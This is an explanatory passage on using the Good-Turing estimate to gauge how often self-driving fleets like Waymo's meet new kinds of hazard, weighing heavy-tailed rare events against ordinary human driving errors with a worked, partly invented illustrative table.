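The Good-Turing estimate is a way to calculate how often a fleet will meet a new kind of event. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / events logged

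Suppose engineers log 1,000 unusual events, sort them by kind and find 120 kinds that appear only once. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a kind they have never seen is about 120 / 1,000, or 12%.

This works because 120 of the 1,000 events are the only ones of their kind in the log, and any of them would have been a surprise if it had come last. If the events come in random order, the last one had a 12% chance of being a surprise, and the next one has about the same chance. *STADS* cites an error limit which implies that an estimate from 1,000 events will typically be within about 3 percentage points of the true value.

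The estimate assumes that events occur independently and that the mix of events stays the same. The San Francisco blackout violated the first assumption, because hundreds of cars had the same problem on the same night. If engineers added the blackout's 1,593 long stoppages to the log as separate events of one kind, the estimate would fall from 12% to under 5%, although they would have learned nothing about other hazards.

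Cars meet a different mix of events in a new city or on a freeway. A log from Phoenix can indicate how often cars in Phoenix will meet something new, but it contains no snowploughs and no traffic breaks on a California freeway. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cases where the test conditions differ from those in use, but the developer has to know how they differ, and a company entering a new city knows this only partly.

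A developer who recalculates the estimate every week and launches as soon as it looks low enough may launch too early because of a run of luck. Li and colleagues also address this problem, with an upper bound that remains valid whenever the developer chooses to stop. They tested their method on records of AI coding agents, not on cars.

The result also depends on how engineers define a kind of event. A sofa, a mattress and a chicken coop in the road could be three kinds seen once each, or one kind, "large object in the lane", seen three times. Pal and colleagues found that dividing the same data into finer categories raised the share of situations with too few examples. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new only if existing fixes would not have prevented it. Under that rule, a car that can treat all large objects alike would encounter fewer new kinds of failure, so abstraction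 would lower the estimate.

### The heavy tail and ordinary mistakes

Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) argues that fixing known problems may barely lower the total risk if surprises on the road are heavy-tailed, with 100,000 kinds instead of 100. The Good-Turing estimate, which is the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, could help show which number is closer. In either case, the developer in Koopman's example would log about 1,000 surprises in a billion test miles. If there were 100 kinds, almost none would appear only once and the estimate would be close to zero, whereas with 100,000 kinds about 990 would appear only once and the estimate would be 99%. Operators could calculate this from their own logs, but none appears to have published the result.

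*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) explains why a good test record can hide the risk from rare events. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, each of which occurs once every 100 million miles. After collecting data for 100 million miles, a developer would have missed about 370 kinds. Together, those missing kinds would occur about once every 270,000 miles. Koopman also warns against ignoring events because they are rare, and compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million lottery tickets would probably not include a jackpot, even though the jackpot is the most important result.

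The main reply is that most harm on the road comes from ordinary mistakes. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that drink played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, although these factors can overlap and were not always the cause. According to *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, an article by the technology industry group NetChoice, 12,429 people died in American drink-driving crashes in 2023. That is more than 20 times the number killed each year by tyre failures and road debris combined. A driver who is always sober could therefore save far more lives than one who drinks but handles every burst tyre and piece of debris perfectly.

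Sobriety and attention probably explain only part of Waymo's advantage. Even if drink, distraction and fatigue caused every fatal crash they played a part in, and no crash involved more than one of them, removing them would prevent 53.5% of fatal crashes, while Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 82%. Other ordinary differences, such as keeping to the speed limit and watching every direction at once, may account for much of the rest.

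### How both arguments can be right

Average risk is how often each kind of situation occurs multiplied by how badly the driver handles it, added up over all situations. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026) uses this sum to explain why large errors in a rare situation can have little effect on a system's average.

The table applies the same idea to driving. The totals for human drivers and the current fleet are Waymo's injury crash rates, but the split between ordinary and unfamiliar situations is invented. The last column shows the rates if engineers removed 90% of the fleet's crashes in ordinary situations and 1% of those in unfamiliar ones, as in Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds.

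| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Fleet now | Fleet after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations | 3.72 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar situations | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Share from unfamiliar situations | 1% | 30% | 81% |

In this example, the fleet has four times as many crashes as human drivers in unfamiliar situations, but 82% fewer overall. It would need about 66 times as many crashes as human drivers in those situations to lose its overall advantage. Waymo's record is therefore compatible with the critics' view that its software handles unforeseen situations worse than people do.

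Koopman's argument applies after the repairs, when unfamiliar situations cause most of the remaining crashes and even perfect driving in all other situations could not bring the total below about 0.20. The fleet could remain much safer than human drivers for years while its progress nearly stopped. A more general ability to handle new situations would then matter more than further work on ordinary driving.

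The balance could be different for deaths. The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one every 92 million. If unfamiliar events caused deaths at that rate, they would cancel the fleet's advantage even if it never killed anyone in ordinary traffic. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that would be about three deaths. The low number of serious-injury crashes is encouraging, but the mileage is still too small to measure a risk of that size precisely.
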